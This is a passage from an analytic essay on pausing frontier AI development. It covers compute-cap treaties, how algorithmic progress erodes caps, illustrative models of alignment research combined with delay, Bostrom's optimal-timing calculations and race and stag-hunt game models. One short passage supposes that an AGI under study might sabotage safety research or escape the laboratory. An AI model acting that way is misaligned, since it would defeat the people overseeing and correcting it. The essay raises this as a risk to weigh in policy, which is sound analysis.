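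The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allow training to be spread over scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. This may be feasible because the field is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

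Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, if diplomacy and sanctions fail, members may sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members agree not to retaliate. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues admit this condition is hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

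Under the treaty's inspection rules, a member may request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The council's founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Both countries would also run their own intelligence efforts. Blocking an inspection would look bad, but it would not prove cheating.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to keep running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. Since then, METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI. A treaty drafted today would probably have to control what large clusters run as well as what they train, which *The Closing Window* describes as substantially harder.

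### How algorithmic progress weakens a cap

Each year, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If this efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after n years a model trained with a capped number of operations C is as capable as one that would have needed C × gⁿ operations at the start. C × gⁿ is called the model's effective compute. If g is 3, effective compute after four years is 3⁴ = 81 times the cap. At the same rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the treaty's limit after about a year.

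Progress of this kind also helps cheats. Carlsmith considers a rogue developer with a tenth of the compute of a leader who has paused. The rogue catches up when gⁿ reaches 10, so everything depends on g:

| g | Effective compute after 2 years | After 4 years | Time for the rogue to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times the cap | 16 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 9 times | 81 times | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 year |
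| 60 | 3,600 times | 13 million times | 7 months |

Current estimates of g cover this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues found somewhat faster progress than earlier work had. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, about 60, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

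The estimates vary partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, which leaves researchers fitting trends to a handful of models. The estimates also measure different things. The MIRI figure describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. That is the right figure for a rogue developer trying to catch up with existing models, but it probably overstates how fast anyone could surpass them, because followers can train on the output of stronger models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. In an effective pause there would be no new, stronger teachers, so followers would presumably slow down as they approached the frontier.

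Even a leaky cap can slow development a good deal, though it doesn't come close to halting it. Without a cap, the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, so with g at 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. After four years it is about 50,000 times its starting level, compared with 81 times under a cap. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a common rule of thumb, the cap slows progress by about 60% with g at 3 and about 40% with g at 10.

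### Whether a cap would slow g

These calculations treat g as fixed, but a cap might reduce it by making experiments harder. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s.

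Caps on compute may have more effect in future. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median amount needed will reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, so the true amounts were higher. However, researchers who were short of compute would use it more carefully.

Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute. Most current language models are based on the Transformer, and its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's summary puts the gain at 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. So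 a lot of what looks like steady invention may be a growing benefit from a few old ideas as developers train larger models. Capping the size of training runs would stop that benefit from growing, and g would fall. If g fell from 3 to 1.5, effective compute after four years would be about 5 times the cap instead of 81 times.

That would greatly strengthen the case for caps, but the evidence is thin. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and the conclusions about large models come from extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and a cap on training would do less to stop people from improving data.

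Barnett's results are consistent with this. The Transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Neither the draft treaty's cap on training nor its limit on clusters would have prevented the discovery, but a strict cap would have kept anyone from getting most of the benefit. AI systems that do research could push g in the other direction, and interviewing human researchers would reveal little about the systems' work.

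Regulators could respond to a leak by lowering the cap, but they would have to divide it by g each year to keep effective compute constant. If g were 3 and they reduced the 16-H100 limit on undeclared clusters at the same rate, that limit would drop below two H100s within two years. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong even if it were possible, which is why they want to restrict research too.

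Carlsmith expects that, for at least a few years, a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody was building a system capable of ending the world. But Carlsmith doubts a pause could last for decades, because a country can hide a small research group much more easily than a data centre, and the surveillance needed to find it would itself be frightening. For controls on chips alone, a few years seems about right if g is near 3 or a cap brings it down, but optimistic if g stays at 10 or more.

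### Stopping everything or only some abilities

The treaty would stop progress in general-purpose AI whether or not a particular model was dangerous. Forethought, a research organisation, prefers to restrict only the most dangerous abilities. It is most worried about AI that can automate AI research, because progress could then become too fast for people to deal with anything else that goes wrong. Under its proposal, an international project would have a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic abilities such as engineering pathogens. Companies could train other large models. Governments would also pay for abilities that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting and finding treaties that benefit both sides.

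Companies would lose less under this approach and so might resist it less, and other countries would have less reason to build a rival industry if they could share in the benefits. Forethought thinks it is enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could work inside those companies and test models during training, and executives who broke the rules could go to prison. The law would not need a perfect definition of the banned ability, just as laws against fraud don't list every way of committing it.

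The comparison with fraud somewhat understates the difficulty, because a fraudster usually knows that the scheme is dishonest, whereas an honest company could build a better programming assistant and find that it also does AI research. Programming ability is one of the main things AI companies sell, and a model that can debug any large project can probably debug a training run. Forethought acknowledges the related risk that someone could fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. A limit on computing operations is cruder, but inspectors can at least count the operations.

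Regulators could instead restrict how companies use their models. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggest identifying which kinds of automated AI research are severely risky and giving companies incentives to move chips and staff from those to safety research and useful applications. A company could then sell a model that is good at programming but not be free to use a million copies of it to develop its successor. Restricting use in this way seems more promising, though it requires regulators to see what happens inside companies' data centres. Fist and Khan have also not yet said where the thresholds should be.

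### What happens when a pause ends

Critics often argue that a pause only stores up progress. While large training runs are illegal, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, developers use the new chips and ideas all at once, and AI improves more in a few months than it otherwise would have in years. People call this stored-up potential an overhang.

Suppose a cap lasts four years and, using the earlier figures, the compute available for a large run would have grown fivefold a year while g stays at 3. Developers at the cap reach 81 times their initial effective compute. When the cap ends, they could train with 625 times as many operations, so their effective compute could jump from 81 to about 50,000 times its initial level. That is no higher than it would have been without the cap, and people have had four more years to prepare. But they have had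 no experience with the systems in between, which is a serious loss if they learn about alignment mainly by studying successive models.

The objection is strongest against a pause that restricts only training. The draft treaty also restricts research and lets the Executive Council limit chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and expand modestly, without stockpiling. Both measures would shrink the overhang. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for bigger training runs, but they would still want many to run existing models, so it would be unwise to rely on lower demand.

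A pause can also end gradually, with regulators raising the cap in steps. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause followed by a return to the race, and would rather have restraint continue at each new level of capability. This is a good reply to the concern about overhang as long as regulators remain in charge. If the agreement collapses because a major country leaves, nobody will be able to raise the cap gradually, and whoever moves first can exploit the overhang. Countries that want a long pause therefore have a strong reason to restrict chips and research as well as training, even though this makes the agreement harder to reach.

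### Political support in late 2026

In 2026, many people in the AI industry asked for a slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading US companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed it. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of a strong chance that everyone could die if development did not slow down. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX then called for slower progress, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Controls on chips might delay development by about that long.

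The US government rejected the idea. President Trump called the warnings a hoax and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Vice President JD Vance told companies that think they are building Frankenstein to stop, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries can regulate themselves. But House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models, which might help with systems that are already running but would not slow down work on new ones.

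China's foreign ministry was also dismissive, describing the calls as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But Amodei had also written in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world, so the ministry's objection is unsurprising. It is weak evidence of how China would react to a treaty that bound both countries equally. Trump's main practical objection, that China would catch up, is likewise an objection to a unilateral slowdown. A verified agreement would partly address it, though not for someone who thinks the danger is a hoax.

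Neither of the governments that the draft treaty depends on has accepted a slowdown. Carlsmith warns against assuming that this will last, since AI could soon affect people's lives much more directly, and countries made enormous efforts in the Second World War once they recognised the threat. *The Closing Window* gives a reason to prepare before governments change their position. A state that refuses inspections can accept them later, but recovering chips that have spread around the world is difficult, and making people forget a better algorithm is almost impossible. The paper recommends that governments start tracking chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and steer small buyers towards renting computing power, though these steps would not slow AI much today.

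Fist and Khan also favour preparing now, and one of their goals is to extend the US lead so that the country has more time to manage the risks. A reader objected that this would presumably mean speeding up the work they may want to slow down. Better export controls could extend the lead without speeding up that work, but they would make it harder to persuade China to sign an agreement.

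## How alignment progress and delay combine to change risk

If governments held AI development back for a few years, how much safer people were afterwards would depend mainly on what alignment researchers achieved in that time. The effects of alignment and restraint are therefore not separate, because the value of one depends on the amount of the other. Whether they strengthen or weaken each other depends on how fast the research goes.

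### A simple model of a pause

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. It has five quantities:

- m is the chance of catastrophe if developers built a dangerously capable system using today's alignment methods.
- a is the yearly rate at which alignment research lowers that chance.
- t is the number of years before such a system arrives anyway.
- T is the number of years added if restraint holds.
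- q is the chance that restraint holds.

After n years of research, the chance of catastrophe is m × exp(−an), where exp is the exponential function. If a is 0.1, the risk falls by about 10% a year, and if a is 0.25, it falls by about 22%. Researchers get t years if restraint fails and t + T years if it holds, so the overall risk is

R = m[(1 − q)exp(−at) + q exp(−a(t + T))]

Without any attempt at restraint, the risk would be m × exp(−at). The gain from restraint is the difference:

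gain = qm[exp(−at) − exp(−a(t + T))]

Suppose that m is 50%, the system is two years away, and an attempt at restraint has a 40% chance of adding five years.

| a | Risk without restraint | Risk if people attempt restraint | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 40.9% | 34.5% | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 30.3% | 21.7% | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 11.6% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 6.8% | 4.1% | 2.7 |

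A pause reduces risk most when research is moderately fast, with a at about 0.25. The extra time is useless if research achieves nothing, and very fast research removes most of the risk in the first two years, leaving little for a pause to reduce.

So alignment and restraint are complements when alignment research is slow and substitutes when it is fast. The effect of raising a therefore also depends on whether anyone attempts restraint. Raising a from 0 to 0.1 lowers the risk by 9 points without an attempt and by nearly 16 with one. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 lowers the risk by 24 points without an attempt but only 18 with one.

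The turning point is at a = ln(1 + T/t)/T, which does not depend on m or q. So someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or that a pause would probably collapse, will put a low value on restraint but has no reason to disagree about whether alignment makes it more valuable. The turning point does depend on when the dangerous system would arrive. If the system were six months away instead of two years, the turning point would rise to 0.48, and if it were five years away, it would drop to 0.14. The sooner people expect the system, the more likely they should be to regard alignment and restraint as complements.

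As in the simpler example in the first section, the answer also depends on measuring risk in percentage points. Restraint removes a fraction q(1 − exp(−aT)) of the risk that would otherwise remain, which is 16% when a is 0.1 and 40% when a is 1. If the reduction is measured as a proportion, faster research always makes restraint more effective.

### Permanent and leaky restraint

The model assumes that somebody eventually builds the dangerous system. If restraint were certain and permanent, nobody would build it, and alignment research could not reduce the risk from that system because the risk would already be zero.

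No government can offer such a guarantee, since algorithms keep improving and research is easy to hide. Suppose instead that a ban has a 90% chance of lasting forever and a 10% chance of failing, in which case the system arrives in two years. If a = 0.25, alignment research lowers the risk from 5% to 3% with the ban and from 50% to 30% without it. The ban reduces the benefit of alignment research by 90%, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, a reduction of two percentage points still saves about 160 million lives in expectation.

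A temporary pause can complement alignment, but a ban that might last forever always substitutes for it. People may therefore disagree about whether alignment research is worthwhile under "restraint" partly because they imagine restraints of different lengths.

The length of a pause matters even more if the plan is to use it to enhance human researchers. Under that plan, a stays near zero for years and then rises sharply, so a five-year pause might achieve almost nothing, while a thirty-year pause might achieve a great deal. Carlsmith expects enhancement of biological brains to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work at the speed of human thought. Copying human brains into software could remove that last delay, but Carlsmith thinks the technology is quite far off and cites an estimate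 that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed this up, though probably not enough to overtake automated alignment research.

### If research slows during the pause

The calculation so far uses the same value of a with or without a pause. But a might be lower during a pause, because researchers would not get more capable models to study. If research goes half as fast during the pause, the gain at a = 0.25 falls from 8.7 points to 5.6. If research stops, the gain is zero, and the pause only postpones the same risk.

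Research could also start well and then run out of useful experiments. Suppose its rate is 0.25 when the pause begins and halves every year. A five-year pause would then gain 3.6 points, 2.0 of them in the first year. Even an unlimited pause would gain only 3.7. A government in this position should care much more about getting a short pause than about extending it.

A pause might instead help research, for instance if companies moved staff and computing power to safety work. If the rate of research progress doubled during the pause, the gain would be 11.1 points. The work allowed and funded during a pause could therefore matter as much as the pause's length.

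### What waiting costs people alive today

Even a perfectly run pause has a downside, because people die while waiting for whatever a safe superintelligence could do for them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long the people now alive should be willing to wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore thinks building one is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette, since a patient who waits may get a better surgeon but may also die before the operation.

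The simplest version of the argument allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, and about 1,400 years with it, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone, people can expect to live (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, so the 97% limit comes mostly from the assumption of very long lives.

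Waiting is usually a better option than either. Let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and d the chance that a person dies of something else in a given year. Each year of waiting lowers P by roughly aP, where a is the yearly rate at which the risk falls. During that year, a fraction d of people die who would have survived a launch with probability 1 − P. Waiting is worthwhile while aP is greater than d(1 − P), so until P falls to about d/(a + d). Bostrom's exact formula also makes a small correction for deaths that would still occur after a successful launch.

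Bostrom sets the death rate, d, at 1/40, or 2.5%. If research lowers the AI risk, P, by 10% a year, people should launch when P falls to 19%. The second column below gives the resulting delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%. The third column applies the same formula with a death rate of 0.75%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay if d is 2.5% | Best delay if d is 0.75% |
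|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 26 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

With Bostrom's death rate, delays are longest when alignment research progresses at a moderate pace, much as restraint helped most at a moderate pace in the earlier model. People have little reason to wait if research is very slow, while if it is very fast, most of the needed work is soon done.

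Carlsmith's lower death rate of 0.75% a year is based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's figure is too high and that the difference is important. Bostrom's forty years is roughly how long the average living person has left, but most of those deaths are decades away because the world's population is fairly young. The lives lost to a five-year pause are those of people who die during it, so 0.75% is more accurate for a short pause. It becomes too low for a long one as today's population ages. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best delay on Bostrom's other assumptions is probably between 9 and 20 years.

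Bostrom's other refinements matter less in this case. The delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount the future by 3% a year. It drops to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good, then rises to 8.4 if, in addition, people value each extra year of life a little less than the one before. The best launch date varies from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not survive until a late one, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours launching sooner.

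### When in the process to wait

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once it exists, they can study AGI itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and very little after that. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly, sometimes faster than would happen by default, and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

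This depends on being able to study the system safely before launch. Bostrom's model counts the risk of catastrophe only at launch, so in the model a system still in the laboratory poses no danger. But a system capable enough to provide the burst of progress may also be able to sabotage the research or escape. If so, the months that are most productive in the model are also dangerous, and there is less reason to hurry towards them.

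Stopping at that point may also be harder. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, agrees that an immediate pause would be hard to arrange but expects a later one to be harder still. In the illustrative model, the early pause has a 40% chance of holding. If research went twice as fast during a late pause as during an early one, the late pause would be better only if its chance of holding was at least 31%.

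### Carlsmith's break-even rate

Carlsmith weighs the benefit of one more year of delay against the risks of waiting. People alive today have a 0.75% chance of dying from something else during that year. Civilisation also risks a different existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, which Carlsmith puts at about 0.1% a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

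In the earlier example, with a at 0.25, a five-year pause that holds lowers the risk from 30.3% to 8.7%, more than 4 points a year. Even the fifth year lowers it by 2.5 points. During the pause, about 300 million people die from ordinary causes, many of whom a superintelligence might have saved, and there is a 0.5% chance of some other existential catastrophe. On these numbers, the benefit of the pause clearly outweighs these harms. The value of q does not affect this comparison, because a pause that collapses immediately neither lowers the risk nor delays the benefits of superintelligence.

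If research is much slower, with a at 0.005, the pause lowers the risk by about 0.25 percentage points a year. That is enough to justify the pause for the sake of civilisation, but not for the sake of people alive today.

If the pace of research halves every year, another year of pause stops being worthwhile after about three years when only present people count, and after about six when the aim is civilisation's survival. The risk of catastrophe would still be above 20% in both cases. Few people would accept launching AI at that level of risk, and they would be right to look first for another kind of research that might do better. But if there were none, waiting longer would add other dangers without making AI much safer. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. He also criticises those who think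 a pause is worthwhile even for a misalignment risk of 1% or less, without asking how fast that risk is falling.

The harm from delay may also change during the pause. AI that already exists could make it easier to engineer a pathogen, and defences might not keep up. Carlsmith counts this as a reason to pause earlier, if people are going to pause at all. Less advanced AI tools could reduce that harm by preventing diseases or other catastrophes. The first years after a safe superintelligence is built might still be dangerous, in which case delaying it would give up less protection than these calculations assume.

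### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation covers only existing people, and he explicitly leaves future generations for later work. Carlsmith calls ignoring them in this context "a morally glaring omission". Extinction would prevent them from ever existing, whereas a few years' delay would do them very little harm.

Including them can change the answer greatly. If the aim is for civilisation to reach a safe future at some point, the background danger in the formula is 0.1% a year instead of 2.5%. If research lowers the AI risk by 10% a year, people should then wait until that risk is just under 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's version. Bostrom acknowledges this, citing an argument from an earlier paper that even very long delays can be justified on this view if they make existential catastrophe less likely.

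*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) examines the same trade-off for humanity as a whole and finds that, even counting future people, accepting a risk of a few percent rather than waiting for certainty could easily be rational. Actors who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk.

Bostrom's model may not describe what people alive today want. Carlsmith points out that if it did, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and most plainly aren't. They aren't obviously mistaken, since they may care more about their children's lives or humanity's survival than about a chance of living for another thousand years. Bostrom's model suggests that older people should generally be readier to gamble on superintelligence. But in *Full speed ahead*, a critical response, Häggström mentions being 58 and worries about being killed by AI before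 reaching 65. Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions abhorrent and reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI. That reading is partly fair, since some of Bostrom's scenarios do favour reaching AGI sooner, but Bostrom also recommends being ready to pause before deployment and says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Could a pause become permanent?

Another objection is that people might never resume AI development after a pause, and would then lose the benefits of superintelligence. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing in the long run and on growing investment in the short run. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare investors away and cause an "AI winter". wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than accepting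 a moderate existential risk.

Bostrom describes a political version of this, in which people could decide each time the launch date arrived that it was too soon, just as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Delays could also recur without anyone being inconsistent, because if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to wait another few decades, each generation of leaders will have good reason to postpone. Competition would normally prevent this, so Bostrom worries about it mainly where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing.

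How much this should count against a pause depends on how likely stagnation is and how bad it would be. In the earlier example, a successful pause lowers the risk from 30.3% to 8.7%. If permanent stagnation were as bad as extinction, the pause would still be worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below 24%. If stagnation were half as bad, the limit would be 52%. Treating stagnation as equivalent to extinction seems wrong, because although people would be deprived of something enormous, they would still be alive and could change their minds.

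wolajacy's mechanism also looks more like a long delay than a permanent halt. Computing would continue to get cheaper, as wolajacy acknowledges, and existing models would remain useful enough to attract some money. Critics of pauses more often fear the opposite, that stored-up chips and ideas would cause a sudden leap when the pause ended. Either could happen, but a pause that drives investors away for good is unlikely to be followed by an explosion of investment.

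Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would probably be a serious mistake, but doubts that humanity could hold back forever, because its restraint will be too imperfect. The easier a ban is to break, the less likely it is to cause permanent stagnation, but the more important alignment research becomes, because the ban is more likely to fail.

Some people also worry that a pause might come too early, when nothing terrible seems about to happen, and make people unwilling to pause again. Grace, in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, replies that a pause now would greatly increase the chance of another one later. Grace adds that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes necessary, because stopping takes time and the danger keeps growing meanwhile. This is a good answer to people who want to save the pause for later. It does not answer wolajacy, and it slightly strengthens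 the fear that pauses could follow one another indefinitely if one pause does make the next more likely.

### What nobody can measure yet

Anyone who wants to use these models for a real decision needs values for m, a, t, T and q, and nobody has a reliable way to measure them.

People's values for m are personal judgements. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI development, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Others who have thought carefully about the question give answers ranging from almost certain to very unlikely. No experiment can settle the matter, because the event would happen at most once.

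The rate a is at least as uncertain, and it matters more to whether alignment and restraint are complements. Researchers can count the faults they have found and fixed in current models, but they don't know how much each fix lowers the chance that a much more capable system causes a catastrophe. Progress might even be negative for a while if models become harder to understand faster than researchers can keep up.

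Being unsure about alignment makes an attempt at restraint look less valuable than a best guess for a suggests, though still well worth making. Suppose someone thinks a is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.25 or 1. Putting the average of these, 0.42, into the formula gives a gain from restraint of about 7.5 points. But the average of the three separate gains is only 4.4 points, because restraint helps little at either extreme.

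The values of t and T depend on how fast AI advances with and without restrictions. Estimates of algorithmic progress alone differ so much that a pause lasting several years under one estimate could last only several months under another. The chance q that restraint holds depends partly on whether people expect it to hold. Carlsmith argues that the United States and China may each prefer to go slowly if the other does and to rush if the other rushes. If so, a widespread belief that restraint is hopeless could make it more likely to fail.

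Alignment progress and delay may also affect each other. Governments are more likely to agree on restraint after a frightening alignment failure, so pauses may happen mostly when alignment research is going badly. Extra years help most if that research is slow but still progressing, but if it is making no progress, they help only if people find a different way to use them.

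## Whether better alignment encourages faster development

In the models of a pause, alignment research does not affect how fast developers want to go. But a developer that thinks its systems have become safer may build the next one sooner, which would undo some of the safety benefit. This is called risk compensation, where people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying competition in AI, gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples. In most such cases, the extra risk-taking cancels only part of the benefit. AI may be different because a company can use a bigger safety margin to get ahead of its rivals.

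Risk compensation is taking more risk in response to a safety improvement. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm. An AI company faces moral hazard however good alignment is, because most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition pushes AI developers to take fewer precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

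A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e measures enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If they all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, at an expected loss of ε/n. The teams have no reason to change s when the gain equals the loss:

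s = µ/(en), or full safety if this is more than 1.

With two teams and enmity (e) and µ both equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the risk.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* gives a more mixed answer, since states may also discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less.

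Armstrong and colleagues do not model alignment research, but it is easy to add. One possibility is that research reduces the alignment tax. If precautions slow a team down only half as much, cutting corners gains half as much, and in the two-team example both teams choose full safety. Another is that research leaves the tax alone but cuts the chance of disaster by some fraction at every level of precaution:

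| Cut in risk at any given level of precaution | Precautions the teams choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 20% |

When research cuts the danger by 20%, the risk rises from 50% to 60% because both teams take fewer precautions. Each precaution now prevents fewer disasters, and winning is worth more because the winner's AI is more likely to work. If the teams had kept their old precautions, the risk would have fallen to 40%. Once they take no precautions, further research can only lower the risk, but it has to more than halve the danger before anyone is better off than at the start.

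### When safer technology raises total risk

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues developed a more general model of the trade-off between safety and performance, which Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app. In it, a safety breakthrough makes any given AI system safer but also lets a company build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. How companies use the breakthrough depends on how close they are to the "performance boundary", where more performance becomes too expensive. Companies at the boundary can't increase performance much further, so the breakthrough lowers risk, but companies well short of it may use the whole benefit to increase performance. Safety research is therefore most reliably useful when companies are reckless, because they are already near the boundary.

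Total risk rises only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the rule that determines the winner takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The table above shows that safer technology could raise total risk, but losing only part of the benefit is much more plausible.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, and each gradually learns more about the technology. At any time a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one example with low enmity, both states behave cautiously if deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they deploy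 it at every opportunity. So research that lowers the risk from just above 20% to just below makes each deployment safer but the states less careful, and the overall chance of disaster rises.

In this model, safety improvements are sure to help only once the states would deploy their most powerful technology at every stage anyway. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because losing is worse for them. Enmity therefore makes safety research less likely to backfire, although it also makes the race more dangerous.

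### Two countries and a stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this view to people who favour racing, and reject it. In the table they use to illustrate it, two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer to hold back together.

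Carlsmith uses a two-country example to explain why the race may be less hopeless. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the two countries share power in some way.

If its rival is going to rush, a country has a strong reason to rush too, since winning means both a lower risk and a better outcome if humanity survives. Now suppose the rival holds back, and let winning be worth 1, extinction 0, and the shared outcome v. Rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9v, so holding back is better for the country if it values the shared outcome at more than 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of the value of winning.

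Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only together, and a hunter who expects the others to wander off does better hunting hare alone. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends largely on what each side expects the other to do. Carlsmith adds that a country may not fit this pattern. If its leaders think the danger is imaginary, they will rush whatever the rival does and may not want an agreement.

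Some company leaders have described their position as a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world. Such statements don't commit anyone to a pause, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms that would each stop if the other did still race until disaster if each has too little trust that the other is rational.

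### How better alignment could break a pact

Carlsmith's example keeps the risks fixed. Suppose alignment research lowers the risk from rushing, for either country, to 20%. Holding back is now worthwhile only if the shared outcome is worth more than 0.8/0.9 of winning:

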